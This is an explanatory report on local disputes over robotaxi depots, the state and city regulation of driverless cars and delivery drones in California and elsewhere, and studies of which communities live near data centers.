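Waymo's strongest complaint about fairness is based on the October 2023 permits. The city approved a 24-hour depot for autonomous cars, the companies invested in it, and two years later the council demanded that it close for seven hours a night. Other operators may hesitate to build in Santa Monica if they cannot rely on the hours in a permit.

However, a permit does not necessarily prevent a nuisance claim. Under California law, an activity is not a nuisance if a statute expressly authorizes it, but courts apply that exception narrowly, and a city permit is not a statute. The city could also argue that permission to charge cars at 3 a.m. did not cover filling an alley with them.

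Waymo also relies on a California law that limits local obstacles to electric vehicle charging unless a project would have a "specific, adverse health or safety impact." A court could apply that law to an order closing chargers at night, or it could decide that the law governs only the approval of charging equipment and that a city may still act against noise from the cars and workers using it.

The permit argument seems stronger against the breadth of the injunction than against the finding of nuisance. The city approved charging parked cars at night, and the injunction stops this even when it is silent. In its December 2025 filing, the city had given the judge the option of ordering other "appropriate measures" to end the nighttime disturbance. Limits on beeping, queues and outdoor work would have preserved more of what the permits allowed, but would have been harder to check at night.

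Santa Monica could have avoided much of this by writing such limits into the permits in 2023, when the operator could still have designed the entrances around them. The city says it has since adopted rules for how fleet charging sites can operate beside homes.

### What the appeal court decided

Waymo filed its notice of appeal on July 30, three days after the injunction, according to MyNewsLA's *Waymo Appeals Overnight Recharging Ban in Santa Monica* (2026). Because an appeal can take a long time, the company also asked the Court of Appeal on August 11 for a writ of supersedeas, an order that pauses a lower court's decision during an appeal.

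The Court of Appeal temporarily paused the injunction on August 14, before the city had filed its opposition. This allowed Waymo to resume overnight work 18 days after Phillips had stopped it. The City of Santa Monica's *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction* (2026) emphasized that the pause did not decide the merits or overturn the trial court's findings.

In September, after reading both sides' arguments, the Court of Appeal extended the pause until the appeal ends. It did not rule that the lots are lawful, that the permits protect Waymo or that Phillips was wrong. The appeal will decide whether the injunction was proper, and a trial would still have to decide whether the lots are a nuisance. Some coverage made the extension sound like a final victory. *Waymo Wins Appeal in Santa Monica Charging Facility Case* (Hall, 2026) says the court "overturned" the earlier ruling, although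 the order it quotes says only that the injunction is "stayed during the pendency of the appeal."

The stay still matters a great deal to the people beside the lots, because a later win for the city cannot restore the sleep they lose during the appeal. If Waymo wins, however, the stay will have spared it months of unnecessary restrictions.

Phillips had scheduled a status conference for October 23 to review possible improvements at the lots. Neither the city nor the local press appears to have published the outcome. Nothing suggests that the appeal or the nuisance case had ended by early December.

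### How other depot sites fared

Decisions elsewhere have depended more on local politics and planning rules than on how many people would hear the depot.

| Site | Proposal | Result | Main opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 301 Toland Street, San Francisco | 44 parking spaces for Waymo employees | City refused it in 2023 | A retired Teamster |
| 825 Sansome Street, San Francisco | Tesla chargers in a public garage | Tesla withdrew after planning approval | Teamsters Local 665 |
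| Josephine Street, San Antonio | Tesla parking and charging | Zoning commission approved it 8–2 in July 2026 | City planning staff and two commissioners |
| South Main Street, Las Vegas | 50-space charging and service yard | Council approved it with conditions in December 2026 | Businesses, landlords and artists |
| Main Library, Santa Monica | Parking for up to 150 Zoox cars | Council authorized a deal in October 2026 | None reported |

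### San Francisco's refusals

Waymo wanted to turn about 21,200 square feet of a San Francisco warehouse at 301 Toland Street into parking for employees of its nearby maintenance site. The building stood among warehouses and other industrial businesses, near an elevated freeway and the city's produce market. The planning commission granted a conditional use permit in March 2023. Mark Gleason, a retired member of the Teamsters union, appealed, and the Board of Supervisors unanimously reversed the decision in May.

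The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Adoption of Findings Related to Disapproval of Conditional Use Authorization* gives the official reasons. A conditional use in San Francisco must be "necessary or desirable for, and compatible with, the neighborhood or the community." The board found that the garage failed this test because it would take up industrial space and add traffic in an area with good public transit, contrary to the city's transit-first policy.

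The concern about industrial space has some merit, since a city that lets warehouses become parking lots one at a time may run out of places for workshops. The traffic argument is weaker, because if each of the 44 spaces served one employee a day, the garage would generate 88 daily car trips in an area already full of trucks. Waymo's existing maintenance site also remained in place after the refusal.

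Gleason's own objections were about jobs. CBS News' *SF supervisors reject proposed Waymo private lot* reports that he said union delivery workers feared losing theirs if Waymo later used the warehouse to distribute packages. City planning staff replied that the permit would not allow this, and Waymo's representative said the company had no plan to do it without permission. When a supervisor asked for a guarantee, a planner conceded that Waymo could later apply for a permit that did allow it. The board's written findings do not mention jobs or deliveries.

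The dispute over 825 Sansome Street was more openly about jobs. In November 2025 the planning commission let Tesla convert the public parking garage there into a partly private one, with chargers for an autonomous fleet. Teamsters Local 665, whose members had long worked in the garage, appealed. Eight of the city's 11 supervisors signed on to the appeal, which strongly suggested that the board would overturn the permit.

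Tesla dropped the project before the hearing. According to Mission Local, the company cited "significant building constraints unrelated to the appeal" but did not explain what they were. The timing makes it hard to rule out the appeal as a reason, though the building may well have been unsuitable. Gleason, by then a spokesperson for the Teamsters, said that the two sides had been working toward an agreement and that Tesla "decided to just leave." The union wanted workers at that charging station, and at any others in the city, to be union members. The supervisors still granted the appeal unanimously.

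In California, state agencies decide whether robotaxis can drive on public streets, so a depot permit is one of the few robotaxi decisions that San Francisco's supervisors can vote on. Depots are therefore an obvious target for people who mainly object to the cars themselves.

### San Antonio and Las Vegas

San Antonio's zoning commission voted on July 21, 2026, to let Tesla park and charge cars on Josephine Street in the Tobin Hill neighborhood, near a public elementary school. City staff had recommended refusal because they thought the use did not fit how the area was developing. Commissioner Melissa Loseff agreed that a district meant to be dense and walkable was the wrong place for it. Another commissioner, Moses Leib Duewel, argued that robotaxis would give people an alternative to driving their own cars and reduce total mileage. The deadhead figures are a reason to doubt that mileage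 would fall. If nearly half of a robotaxi's miles are empty, replacing a private car trip with a robotaxi ride could almost double the miles driven for that trip.

According to the San Antonio Report, the landowner's attorney said that Tesla had chosen the lot partly because it had enough electricity, and that the cars could avoid the streets in front of the school. Cities can push depots only so far into quieter places, because a remote lot without a strong grid connection may be useless to the operator. The vote may not have been the last step, because San Antonio's zoning commission normally advises the city council, which makes the final decision on zoning changes.

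On December 2, 2026, the Las Vegas city council unanimously approved a service yard on a vacant lot of just over an acre in the Arts District, a decision covered in KNPR's *Nevada traffic safety, rising flu cases and Arts District robotaxi yard* (2026). Operators will charge, clean and repair driverless cars there. The conditions include money for public art, a pedestrian walkway, street improvements and a wrought-iron fence instead of a brick wall, according to The Las Vegas Focal's *Las Vegas Council Greenlights Robotaxi Yard in Arts District* (2026).

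Those conditions mostly concern how the yard will look from the sidewalk. None of those reported limits the yard's hours, reversing alarms or queue lengths, which were the main problems in Santa Monica. The lack of such limits may matter less beside a restaurant and a wedding venue than beside homes, but the conditions would give nearby residents little recourse if the yard turned out to be noisy.

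The businesses mainly worried about losing foot traffic. Before the vote, the owners of the restaurant and the wedding venue said a gated yard would create a dead zone in a walkable district, according to The Las Vegas Focal's *Arts District Businesses to City Council* (2026). Others objected that the chargers would serve a single company and that no condition protected a mural on the neighboring substation. The Las Vegas Focal's *Las Vegas Council Approves Robotaxi Charging Depot in Arts District* names the developer as Voltare, possibly a misspelling of Voltera, the operator of the Santa Monica lots.

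Many business owners also said they learned of the project only days before the council's vote, although the planning commission had already approved it. A landlord, Becky Miller, said "the ink was dry before we knew it was even coming in." The council heard about 30 minutes of public comment. Earlier notice might not have changed the result, but it would have given the neighbors time to ask for conditions on how the yard would operate.

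### Parking Zoox cars under a library

Santa Monica began negotiating to host another company's cars while it was fighting Waymo in court. On October 13, 2026, the council voted 6–0 to let city staff complete a deal for Zoox to park up to 150 robotaxis in city facilities, mostly in the Main Library garage. The city expected at least $500,000 a year, according to *Santa Monica Zoox Robotaxi Parking Deal at Main Library* (Hall, 2026). With 150 cars, that minimum would be about $3,300 per car a year, or $9 a night.

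The library has several advantages over the Broadway lots. Much of its parking is empty, and the cars would mostly be underground and away from homes. The proposal is a pilot of up to one year, so the city could end it fairly easily. But the city would have to keep the garage open at night and provide enough staff.

Zoox would charge its cars somewhere else, so the noisiest part of a depot's work may affect other people instead. Separate sites also add deadhead miles, which the cars drive without passengers. If the charging station were 3 miles from the library and each of 150 cars made one round trip a day, the fleet would drive 900 miles a day between parking and charging.

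The fee would go to the city, with nothing set aside for people near the garage. It would also give Santa Monica a financial interest in robotaxi parking while it regulates competing private sites. Cities often rent out parking, so this interest is not improper in itself, but a company that loses a permit dispute could reasonably ask whether the city was protecting nearby residents or its own tenant.

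### Noise, jobs and housing

People oppose depots for different reasons, and a remedy for one complaint may not address another. Quieter cars, a different entrance or shorter hours would help a neighbor in Santa Monica who cannot sleep. These changes would not help a garage attendant in San Francisco whose job the new depot eliminates, but a promise to hire union members could.

Planning hearings tend to obscure these differences because opponents have to frame their objections in terms of the zoning rules. A union that fears for its members' jobs may argue about transit policy, as at Toland Street. The board can then refuse a project for a reason that would remain even if the applicant addressed the union's concern. Counting refused depots would also overstate how often cities act to protect nearby residents, since neither San Francisco refusal was based on evidence that people were losing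 sleep.

Even a quiet depot with well-paid workers can compete with housing for land, because both need to be near a lot of people. Eskenazi (2026), in *Are autonomous vehicles and San Francisco development on a collision course?*, points out that the sites closest to robotaxi customers are often sensible places for homes too.

The San Antonio lot shows why housing losses are hard to measure. Its owner had planned 900 apartments there but abandoned the plan after costs rose over three years. If the apartments would have stayed on hold anyway, the Tesla lease takes no homes from the city and puts an idle lot to use. But if construction would have become affordable two years into a seven-year lease, the depot delays 900 apartments by five years.

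A short lease reduces that risk, but operators may resist one because chargers and grid connections are expensive and take years to pay off. A city that wants to use the land for housing later could approve a depot for a fixed period, long enough for the operator to recover the cost of the equipment, and require a new hearing before any extension.

### Which neighborhoods get depots

Nobody appears to have published a study of which neighborhoods get robotaxi depots, or whether their residents are richer or poorer than those elsewhere in the same city. The cases above include an industrial part of San Francisco, apartments near the center of Santa Monica and an arts district in Las Vegas. They can't answer the question because they are mostly known through objections, and a depot among warehouses that nobody fought over would rarely make the news.

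Depots could plausibly be concentrated in either richer or poorer neighborhoods. Operators want to be near riders, which may draw depots toward busy, fairly prosperous districts. They also need cheap land, suitable zoning and a strong electricity supply, which may push depots toward industrial areas, where nearby homes are often less expensive. Organized opposition could make this more likely if wealthier neighborhoods are better at blocking depots.

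To test this, researchers would need a complete list of depots, including uncontested ones. They could then compare the people living within a few hundred feet of each depot with those living near other lots of similar zoning, size, power supply and distance from riders. Comparing depot neighborhoods with the whole city would be misleading, because most residential streets could never have had a depot. Researchers would also need to account for the number of cars at each site and their hours, since ten cars parked quietly should not count the same as sixty coming and going all night.

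## Testing of autonomous vehicles and drones in neighborhoods

In California, two state agencies decide where driverless cars may operate. A city can refuse a robotaxi depot, but it cannot keep the cars off its streets. The city is still responsible for running those streets, and its fire engines and buses have to get past any car that stops in the wrong place.

### Who authorizes the cars

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test driverless cars on public roads and later open the cars to the public. Before a public launch, the company has to specify the area where its cars will drive, and the DMV has to be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of death or injury. The company needs another approval to expand that area.

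The California Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company may charge for rides. It requires insurance and a passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as how riders find the right car and contact the company during a trip. The plan mainly concerns riders rather than residents along the route.

This arrangement gives little opportunity for local objections. The DMV approved a large expansion of Waymo's territory on November 21, 2025, but the public could not protest to the commission until Waymo filed a revised safety plan two months later. San Diego's Metropolitan Transit System then warned that stalled cars could block its buses and trolley tracks. It also said that robotaxis would harm the taxi trade, which it regulates, and that cities should have a say in whether the service operates there.

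In *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, Huneycutt (2026) set aside the protest and approved the expansion on the commission's behalf. Huneycutt wrote that road safety was the DMV's job, and that taxi competition and local control belonged in a separate rulemaking. Commission staff could consider only whether the safety plan met existing rules. Like the residents at Imperial County's lot merger hearing, the transit agency had taken its main concerns to officials who had no power over them.

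### San Francisco's 2023 objection

On August 10, 2023, the commission let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, at any hour and with any number of cars. A month later, San Francisco (2023) objected to this lack of limits in an application for rehearing. Waymo also had no duty to report when its cars blocked streets or emergency crews. The city wanted the commission to collect more data and approve the service in stages, each depending on how well the cars had performed.

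The city argued that the commission had gathered too little evidence, had failed in its duty to protect public safety and should have carried out an environmental review. The commission had acknowledged that driverless cars were interfering with firefighters and public transit, but it approved the permit because Waymo had met the requirements of an earlier commission decision. The commission modified the approval in November 2023 but left the permit in place, and Waymo has since won three expansions.

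The dispute was largely about whether those minimum requirements were enough once evidence of problems had appeared. A company that follows published rules can reasonably expect a permit. But the city had a strong case for requiring reports, because that would not have kept any cars off the road. Its case for capping the fleet was harder to make, since nobody was collecting the data needed to show how many cars the streets could handle.

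### What residents and emergency crews report

Some residents complain about cars that work as intended but keep coming back. In 2021, people living on a dead-end block of San Francisco's 15th Avenue told the television station KPIX that Waymo test cars kept driving in and turning around, up to 50 times a day. This kind of nuisance hardly appears in official counts because legal turns aren't logged as incidents.

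San Francisco logged almost 600 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between June 2022 and June 2023, including unexpected stops and erratic driving. The fire department had 55 written reports by August 7, 2023. These counts mostly concern blocked streets. Firefighters described cars that blocked station exits, came close to hoses or drove into emergency scenes. Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson said that firefighters can't watch a driverless car "when we've got ladders to throw." Most firefighters don't carry phones when they respond to emergencies, so they can't easily call the company for help.

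The largest disruption came on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. Waymo said that its cars are meant to handle a dead signal like a four-way stop, but that an outage this large was out of the ordinary. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymo cars were crowding the intersection outside his apartment and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them.

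The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops rather than cars. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Ten months later, Bloomberg counted only a little over 1,200 Waymo cars in the San Francisco area.

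| What happened | Count | Who counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street interference, June 2022 to June 2023 | Almost 600 | City, from reports by workers and the public | Unknown mileage, all companies |
| Interference with firefighters, to August 2023 | 55 | Fire department staff | Unknown mileage, all companies |
| Cars that Waymo staff had to retrieve, to August 2023 | 58 | Waymo | Unknown mileage, Waymo only |
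| Stops of two minutes or more in the blackout | Nearly 1,600 | Waymo | Unknown number of cars |
| Retrievals by hand in the blackout | At least 63 | City and Waymo | Nearly 1,600 stops |

The first two counts include only incidents that someone noticed and reported. Without mileage, they can't show whether the cars improved as fleets grew, or whether the cars block streets more often than human drivers do. People also double-park in front of fire engines, but a firefighter can tell a driver to move.

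The blackout figures are more informative because they share a common total. Somebody retrieved the car by hand in only about 4 percent of the stops, but at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, and an ambulance lost 40 minutes. Dispatchers waited up to 53 minutes for help from the company, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026), an article for the state's league of cities. Waymo had reported in 2023 that resolving a retrieval took 10 minutes on average, which was little guide to how long the worst cases could last.

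### What has changed since 2023

California has addressed part of San Francisco's complaint by regulating how companies respond to problems. One law, due to take effect in summer 2026, will let police cite driverless cars for traffic violations, Putman reported for the news site Police1.

A broader law, SB 1246, passed in September 2026. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), companies will have to send a technician immediately when a car crashes or an emergency official asks for help, and to warn local authorities of fleetwide failures. They will also have to give the DMV quarterly data on obstructions and response times. City attorneys will be able to sue over some violations, and the penalties will go to the city or county that sues.

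The quarterly reports could finally provide a rate of obstructions per mile. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in one quarter last summer. If companies reported 600 obstructions over that distance, the rate would be 18 per million miles. But the law does not take effect until July 2028, almost five years after San Francisco asked for such reports, and it does not let cities limit the cars' operating area, hours or fleet size.

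The DMV can limit where the cars go. On November 11, 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety." According to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles. Waymo replied that the construction incident caused no injuries or collisions and said it was working with the state to resume. The ban also covers driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), but Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a specialist in the car.

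In 2023, San Francisco complained about Waymo cars driving into construction zones where city employees were working. The freeway ban does not protect those workers, and it may put more cars on ordinary streets because trips that used a freeway now need another route.

### San Diego asks for local control

On September 14, 2026, a month after the commission approved Waymo's expansion, San Diego's city council voted unanimously to ask the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). The resolution does not itself restrict driverless cars. Local transportation officials repeated the request in November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026).

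Other cities have also asked for local control. In 2024, San Francisco backed a local control bill by State Senator Dave Cortese (Teamsters, 2024), but it never became law. *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles* (Rubio-Cornejo, 2025) advised the Los Angeles council to support such bills. Cortese then wrote SB 1246, which lets cities enforce response rules but gives them no veto.

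Waymo had answered the same demand in February in its reply to the transit agency's protest. It said the commission had already considered a local veto and rejected it because it would create a patchwork of rules. This is a serious practical objection because Waymo's territory covers parts of 18 counties, and a single refusal in the middle could cut off trips between cities that both want the service.

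A veto could also serve people who mainly want to keep out a competitor. Times of San Diego (2026) reported that when the transit board called for local control in January, Councilmember Sean Elo-Rivera, the chair of its taxi committee, objected to companies that "quietly replace people with machines." As in San Francisco's depot disputes, his complaint was about jobs, not blocked streets. The commission also received 29 responses in favor of the expansion, including some from organizations of blind people, who have more to gain than most from driverless cars.

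SB 1246 looks like a better remedy than a veto for blocked streets, because it targets slow responses without depriving anyone of rides. It does much less for someone whose street has become a regular route for empty cars. A city could address that with limits on particular streets or hours, which would disrupt the network less than a ban, but it would need the state's permission.

### Delivery drones

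Drone noise comes from above, so walls and earth banks can't shield houses from it. Flying higher reduces the noise on the ground, but a drone still has to descend to make a delivery. People beside its base hear every takeoff and landing.

In 2024 Amazon sought federal approval to increase daily flights at its drone base in College Station, Texas, from about 200 to 469. Neighbors had complained about the noise, and the mayor took their concerns to the Federal Aviation Administration. Over a 12-hour day, 469 flights would mean a takeoff or landing at the base about every 46 seconds, while a household elsewhere in the delivery area might hear only a few drones a day. Amazon stopped flying from the base in 2025.

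The federal government controls the airspace, but a city can control the land a drone takes off from, so San Francisco had more say over DoorDash's drones than it has over Waymo's cars. The food delivery company leased a 34,325-square-foot warehouse at 1960 Folsom Street in the Mission District, where it expected to employ about 200 people, according to Potrero View. It wanted to test drones inside the warehouse, and in the parking lot between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m.

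In August 2025 San Francisco's zoning administrator classified DoorDash's drone tests as a laboratory use, which the zoning allowed by right. Teamsters Local 665 appealed in September (San Francisco Board of Appeals, *Notice of Appeal*, 2025). Local News Matters reported that the union's principal officer, Tony Delorio, objected to drones that can fly 150 feet up at 65 miles per hour beside families in affordable housing. DoorDash said that most testing would be indoors and that the goal was not to test flight operations.

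Delorio was describing what the drones could do, which may be very different from what DoorDash would have done with them in a parking lot. But because the approval was by right, neighbors had no hearing where they could ask for a written limit on height, speed or noise.

The Board of Appeals denied the union's appeal on November 19. A week later the union asked for another hearing, partly because only three of the five members had been present, according to Waldron (2025). The case ended without a new ruling. The minutes of the San Francisco Board of Appeals (2026) record only that the case was withdrawn before the January 28 meeting.

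By then the union's allies had won at the Board of Supervisors. Legislation by Supervisor Jackie Fielder requires a conditional use permit for outdoor drone testing in the type of industrial district where DoorDash had its site. The rule lasts 18 months, so it should expire around mid-2027. Fielder's aide said it was not a barrier to such projects. The permit requirement gives neighbors a hearing, although Fielder mostly cited preserving blue-collar jobs as the reason for it.

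### Who lives in the test areas

There is little evidence on the income or race of people who live where companies test cars and drones. Waymo's filings don't show which streets its cars use, so a map of the permits would show a quiet cul-de-sac the same way as a street the cars drive down hundreds of times a day.

Companies may test where rules are loose and residents have little power to resist, which would place more of the burden on poorer neighborhoods. Alternatively, they may test where they expect paying riders, which would put more of the testing in dense and fairly prosperous districts.

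Robotaxi companies in California seem to have little reason to look for neighborhoods that won't object, because cities there cannot refuse the cars. Loose rules could matter more when a company chooses between states, or for drones, which need a site on the ground. DoorDash chose a site next to affordable housing, in a district where the city at first allowed its drone tests by right. But the site was also about two miles from its headquarters, so convenience may explain the choice just as well.

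To find out which neighborhoods get the most autonomous vehicle traffic, researchers would need vehicle location records from the companies. They could count passes per street, separate trips with riders from empty and test driving, and compare the results with census data. They would also need to count rides taken by residents, because a neighborhood that gets the traffic without the service is worse off than one that gets both.

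## Which communities live near data centers

Researchers know more about who lives near data centers than about who lives near robotaxi depots or testing zones. Two national studies of data centers cover different sites and measure different things, so both can be right even though their findings seem to conflict. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, conclude that US data centers are not systematically in poorer or less white places. Hampton and Nost (2025), in *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution*, find that people near one group of data centers are disproportionately people of color and breathe dirtier air than most Americans.

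### All sites, by census tract

Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues, from Arizona State University and two University of California campuses, used a commercial database of 5,105 data center campuses, including announced ones. They compared the census tracts of campuses opening between 2010 and 2030 with the country's other tracts. They used 2020 census figures throughout, so any trend reflects where companies build, not changes in who lives there. They did not look at people within a set distance of each site.

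| Average for the tracts | Opened 2010–2023 | Opened 2024–2025 | Planned 2026–2030 | Other tracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometer | 1,534 | 610 | 383 | About 2,080 |
| Median income | $95,216 | $112,908 | $91,608 | About $85,700 |
| In poverty | 14% | 9% | 11% | 14% |
| Non-Hispanic white | 50% | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| Living in rural areas | 8% | 22% | 41% | About 22% |

The table supports the conclusion about income. In every period, tracts with data centers had higher incomes than other tracts and no more poverty. Planned data centers are going to tracts about a fifth as dense as the rest.

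The conclusion about race is too broad, because only the planned sites are in whiter tracts than average. Tracts where data centers opened between 2010 and 2023 were 50 percent white, compared with 58 percent elsewhere, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The comparison also leaves out data centers that opened before 2010, many of which are probably in cities.

### Regulated sites, within a mile

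Hampton and Nost wrote their study for the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a research network that tracks federal environmental data. They examined 550 data centers, just under 10 percent of the US total, that the EPA regulates under laws such as the Clean Air Act. About 4 million people live within a mile of them. Hampton and Nost took race, income and air pollution figures for each census block group, an area smaller than a tract, from an archived EPA screening tool and compared them with national and state levels.

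The neighbors' exposure to PM2.5, nitrogen dioxide and diesel particles was above the national median. Within the one-mile zones, block groups with more people of color tended to have higher levels of all three pollutants. The racial gap was smaller within states, especially for PM2.5.

Residents near these data centers were usually not disproportionately poor by national standards, so the two studies largely agree about income. Within states, though, low-income block groups near data centers tended to have more nitrogen dioxide and diesel particles.

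Hampton and Nost caution that their pollution figures are not specific to data centers. Traffic produces a lot of nitrogen dioxide and diesel soot in cities, so people living near an urban data center would probably breathe dirtier air than most Americans even if its generators never ran. Isolating the data centers' contribution would have required comparing these neighborhoods with similar ones that have no data center.

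### The move to rural land

Much of the disagreement about the race of people living near data centers comes from whether studies cover operating or planned sites. Pew Research Center finds that 87 percent of operating data centers are in urban areas, while 67 percent of planned ones are in rural areas. Nearly a third of U.S. data centers are in the Washington, Chicago, Dallas, New York and Phoenix metropolitan areas, according to NYU Tandon School of Engineering. These areas are more racially diverse than most of the rural United States, so a study of operating sites will tend to find fewer white neighbors than a study of planned ones.

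Some rural host communities have many Hispanic or low-income residents. *More Than Half of Washington State's Data Centers* (Inside Climate News) reports that 45 percent of residents in Grant County, Washington, are Hispanic and that data centers use 37 percent of the county's energy. In Coweta County, Georgia, commissioners rezoned 832 rural acres for a data center campus across from an elementary school where nearly 60 percent of students live in poverty. *Nearly 1,900 U.S. Public Schools Within a Mile of a Data Center* (Jacobson, 2026) describes a campaign there to overturn the decision.

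The average income of host tracts is already falling as construction moves outward. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues show that tract income peaks at about 500 people per square kilometer, roughly the density of an outer suburb, and is lower in both denser and more rural places. The data centers that opened in 2024 and 2025 were in tracts near that peak, and many planned ones are in poorer, more rural tracts. The researchers suggest that small rural governments may also get worse terms from developers because they have fewer lawyers and planners. They did not test this, but Saline Township's settlement shows how the cost of a lawsuit can burden a small community.

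Developers will probably cancel many of the planned sites. If they built every site in the database, data centers would use 2,086 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than three times the central Berkeley forecast. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues assume that the sites that get built will resemble the full list. That assumption could be wrong if wealthier places are better at stopping projects. Resistance is most common in lower-income neighborhoods, though, according to an analysis by Geoff Holtzman in TechRadar's *The working class are rallying to oppose data centers*.

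### Counting sites and counting residents

Researchers using the same list of data centers can reach opposite conclusions about the race of nearby residents, depending on whether they average across sites or count the people living near them. Suppose nine rural data centers have 200 neighbors each and one urban data center has 20,000. The urban site makes up only a tenth of the site average, even though about 92% of all the neighbors live near it.

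| | Sites | All neighbors | Nonwhite neighbors | Nonwhite share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | 9 | 1,800 | 180 | 10% |
| Urban | 1 | 20,000 | 16,000 | 80% |
| Total | 10 | 21,800 | 16,180 | 74% |

In the example, the area around the average site is (9 × 10% + 1 × 80%) / 10 = 17 percent nonwhite, but 74 percent of all neighbors are nonwhite. Tracts without data centers are about 42 percent nonwhite in Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues' data. The typical site in the example is therefore in a much whiter area than those tracts, even though most people living near a site are nonwhite.

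The site average is better for predicting which communities will have to negotiate with developers. The count of residents is closer to what people usually mean by who bears the costs, but it doesn't account for some neighbors being affected more than others.

If the rural sites are giant campuses that expose each neighbor to ten times as much noise as the urban site does, the rural neighbors' total exposure is 1,800 × 10 = 18,000 units, against 20,000 for the urban neighbors. Nonwhite residents then bear (180 × 10 + 16,000) / 38,000, or 47 percent, of the total exposure. A study that combined small urban server buildings with gigawatt campuses would need to weight residents by their exposure in this way to compare the burden on different groups.

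### What counts as near

Census tracts are a poor measure of distance to a data center because they contain similar numbers of people but vary greatly in area. A tract of 4,000 people covers about one square kilometer in a dense city, but 400 square kilometers in countryside with ten people per square kilometer. A tract comparison can therefore leave out a city resident who lives across the street from a data center and include a farmer who lives 16 kilometers away.

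A fixed radius avoids this problem, but the result depends heavily on the distance chosen. Pew Research Center finds that 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of a data center, or 42 percent if planned sites are included. Nine in ten data centers are within five miles of another, so most people who live near one live near several. *Distribution of Coal Power, Pollution, and Poverty* finds that 0.83 percent of Americans live within three miles of a coal plant and 41 percent live within 50 miles, about the same share as live within five miles of a data center.

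Jacobson reports that Brown University researchers found 1,878 public schools, about 2 percent of the US total, within a mile of a data center that is operating or approved for construction. California has 602 of these schools. The team also plans to publish a finding that students at these schools have lower math scores. One of the researchers told Jacobson that they could rule out every other explanation, but that would be very hard because schools near data centers may also be closer to highways and industry.

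Hampton and Nost counted 4 million people living within a mile of 550 data centers. Mahoney's article *After a white town rejected a data center* presents that figure as the number of Americans within a mile of any data center, which must be higher because the count covers only those 550 sites. The article's subheading also describes the communities closest to data centers as "overwhelmingly" nonwhite, but Hampton and Nost used that word for the most polluted neighborhoods within the one-mile zones.

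### Comparing neighborhoods in the same state

The newest national study, Multiracial Democracy Project's *Redlining in the Age of AI* (2026), comes from researchers at George Washington University and American University. They compared 5,291 data center locations with the makeup of 81,000 census tracts. Gault (2026), in *Black Neighborhoods Are Twice as Likely To House a Data Center*, reports these results, relative to white neighborhoods in the same state:

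| Majority group in the neighborhood | Odds of hosting a data center |
|---|---|
| Black | 2.2 times as high |
| Hispanic | 2.6 times as high |
| Asian | 4.2 times as high |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 2 percent of white neighborhoods had a data center, their odds would be 2/98. If the odds for majority-Black neighborhoods were 2.2 times as high, about 4.3 percent of them would have one. "Twice as likely" is therefore a fair summary, though nearly 96 percent of majority-Black neighborhoods would still have none.

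The gaps remained after the researchers accounted for population, income, education, land costs and distance to major transmission lines, among other factors. Dhanaraj Thakur, a co-author, doubts that developers deliberately choose communities of color. The study points to redlining, the practice of denying people of color loans and keeping them in certain neighborhoods. For example, Gault says companies often built transmission lines through Black neighborhoods, and those lines now attract data centers.

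This history is plausible, but distance to transmission lines cannot explain the odds in the table, because the researchers had already adjusted for it. Industrial zoning or fiber routes might explain some of the gap, though both could also reflect past segregation. Adjusting for population does little to distinguish urban tracts from rural ones, because their populations are similar. If the model did not also adjust for density, some of the racial gap could arise because cities have both more data centers and more people of color.

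The high odds for Asian neighborhoods suggest that proximity to technology companies also matters. The San Jose metropolitan area, in Silicon Valley, has a large Asian population and, by NYU Tandon's count, 130 data centers. The local computing industry is a more obvious explanation there than redlining.

The study finds that hyperscale sites, by contrast, are mostly in white rural communities, which fits Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues' figures for planned data centers. The racial gap in the full sample must therefore come mainly from smaller data centers, including co-location facilities, where several companies rent space. Malik, Kraft and Falken's *U.S. Schools' Proximity to Environmental Hazard Sites* finds that Black students are 86 percent more likely, and low-income students 40 percent more likely, to attend a school within a quarter mile of a hazardous site. Existing data centers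 resemble those sites in their racial pattern but not their income pattern.

### Living near a site and breathing its pollution

The people living closest to a data center are not always the ones who breathe its pollution. xAI's Southaven turbines are in Mississippi, but most people in the pollution hotspot are Black residents of Tennessee. A study that counted only residents of the turbines' census tract would leave those people out.

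Most data centers take power from the grid, so much of their pollution comes from power plants elsewhere. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues estimate the resulting damage from local air pollution at $1.2 million a year for the average data center that opened between 2010 and 2023, and $4.9 million for one opening between 2024 and 2030, mainly because the newer data centers are about five times as large. The estimates do not show who breathes the pollution. A data center in a white farming county could draw power from a plant beside a Black neighborhood, or the reverse.

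The team also divided the projected growth in pollution damage between 2024 and 2030 into the part that comes from using more electricity and the part that comes from shifting data centers toward regions with cleaner or dirtier electricity. Greater electricity use accounts for 97.5 percent of the increase, and the team concludes that policies to influence where data centers are built would do little to reduce the total.

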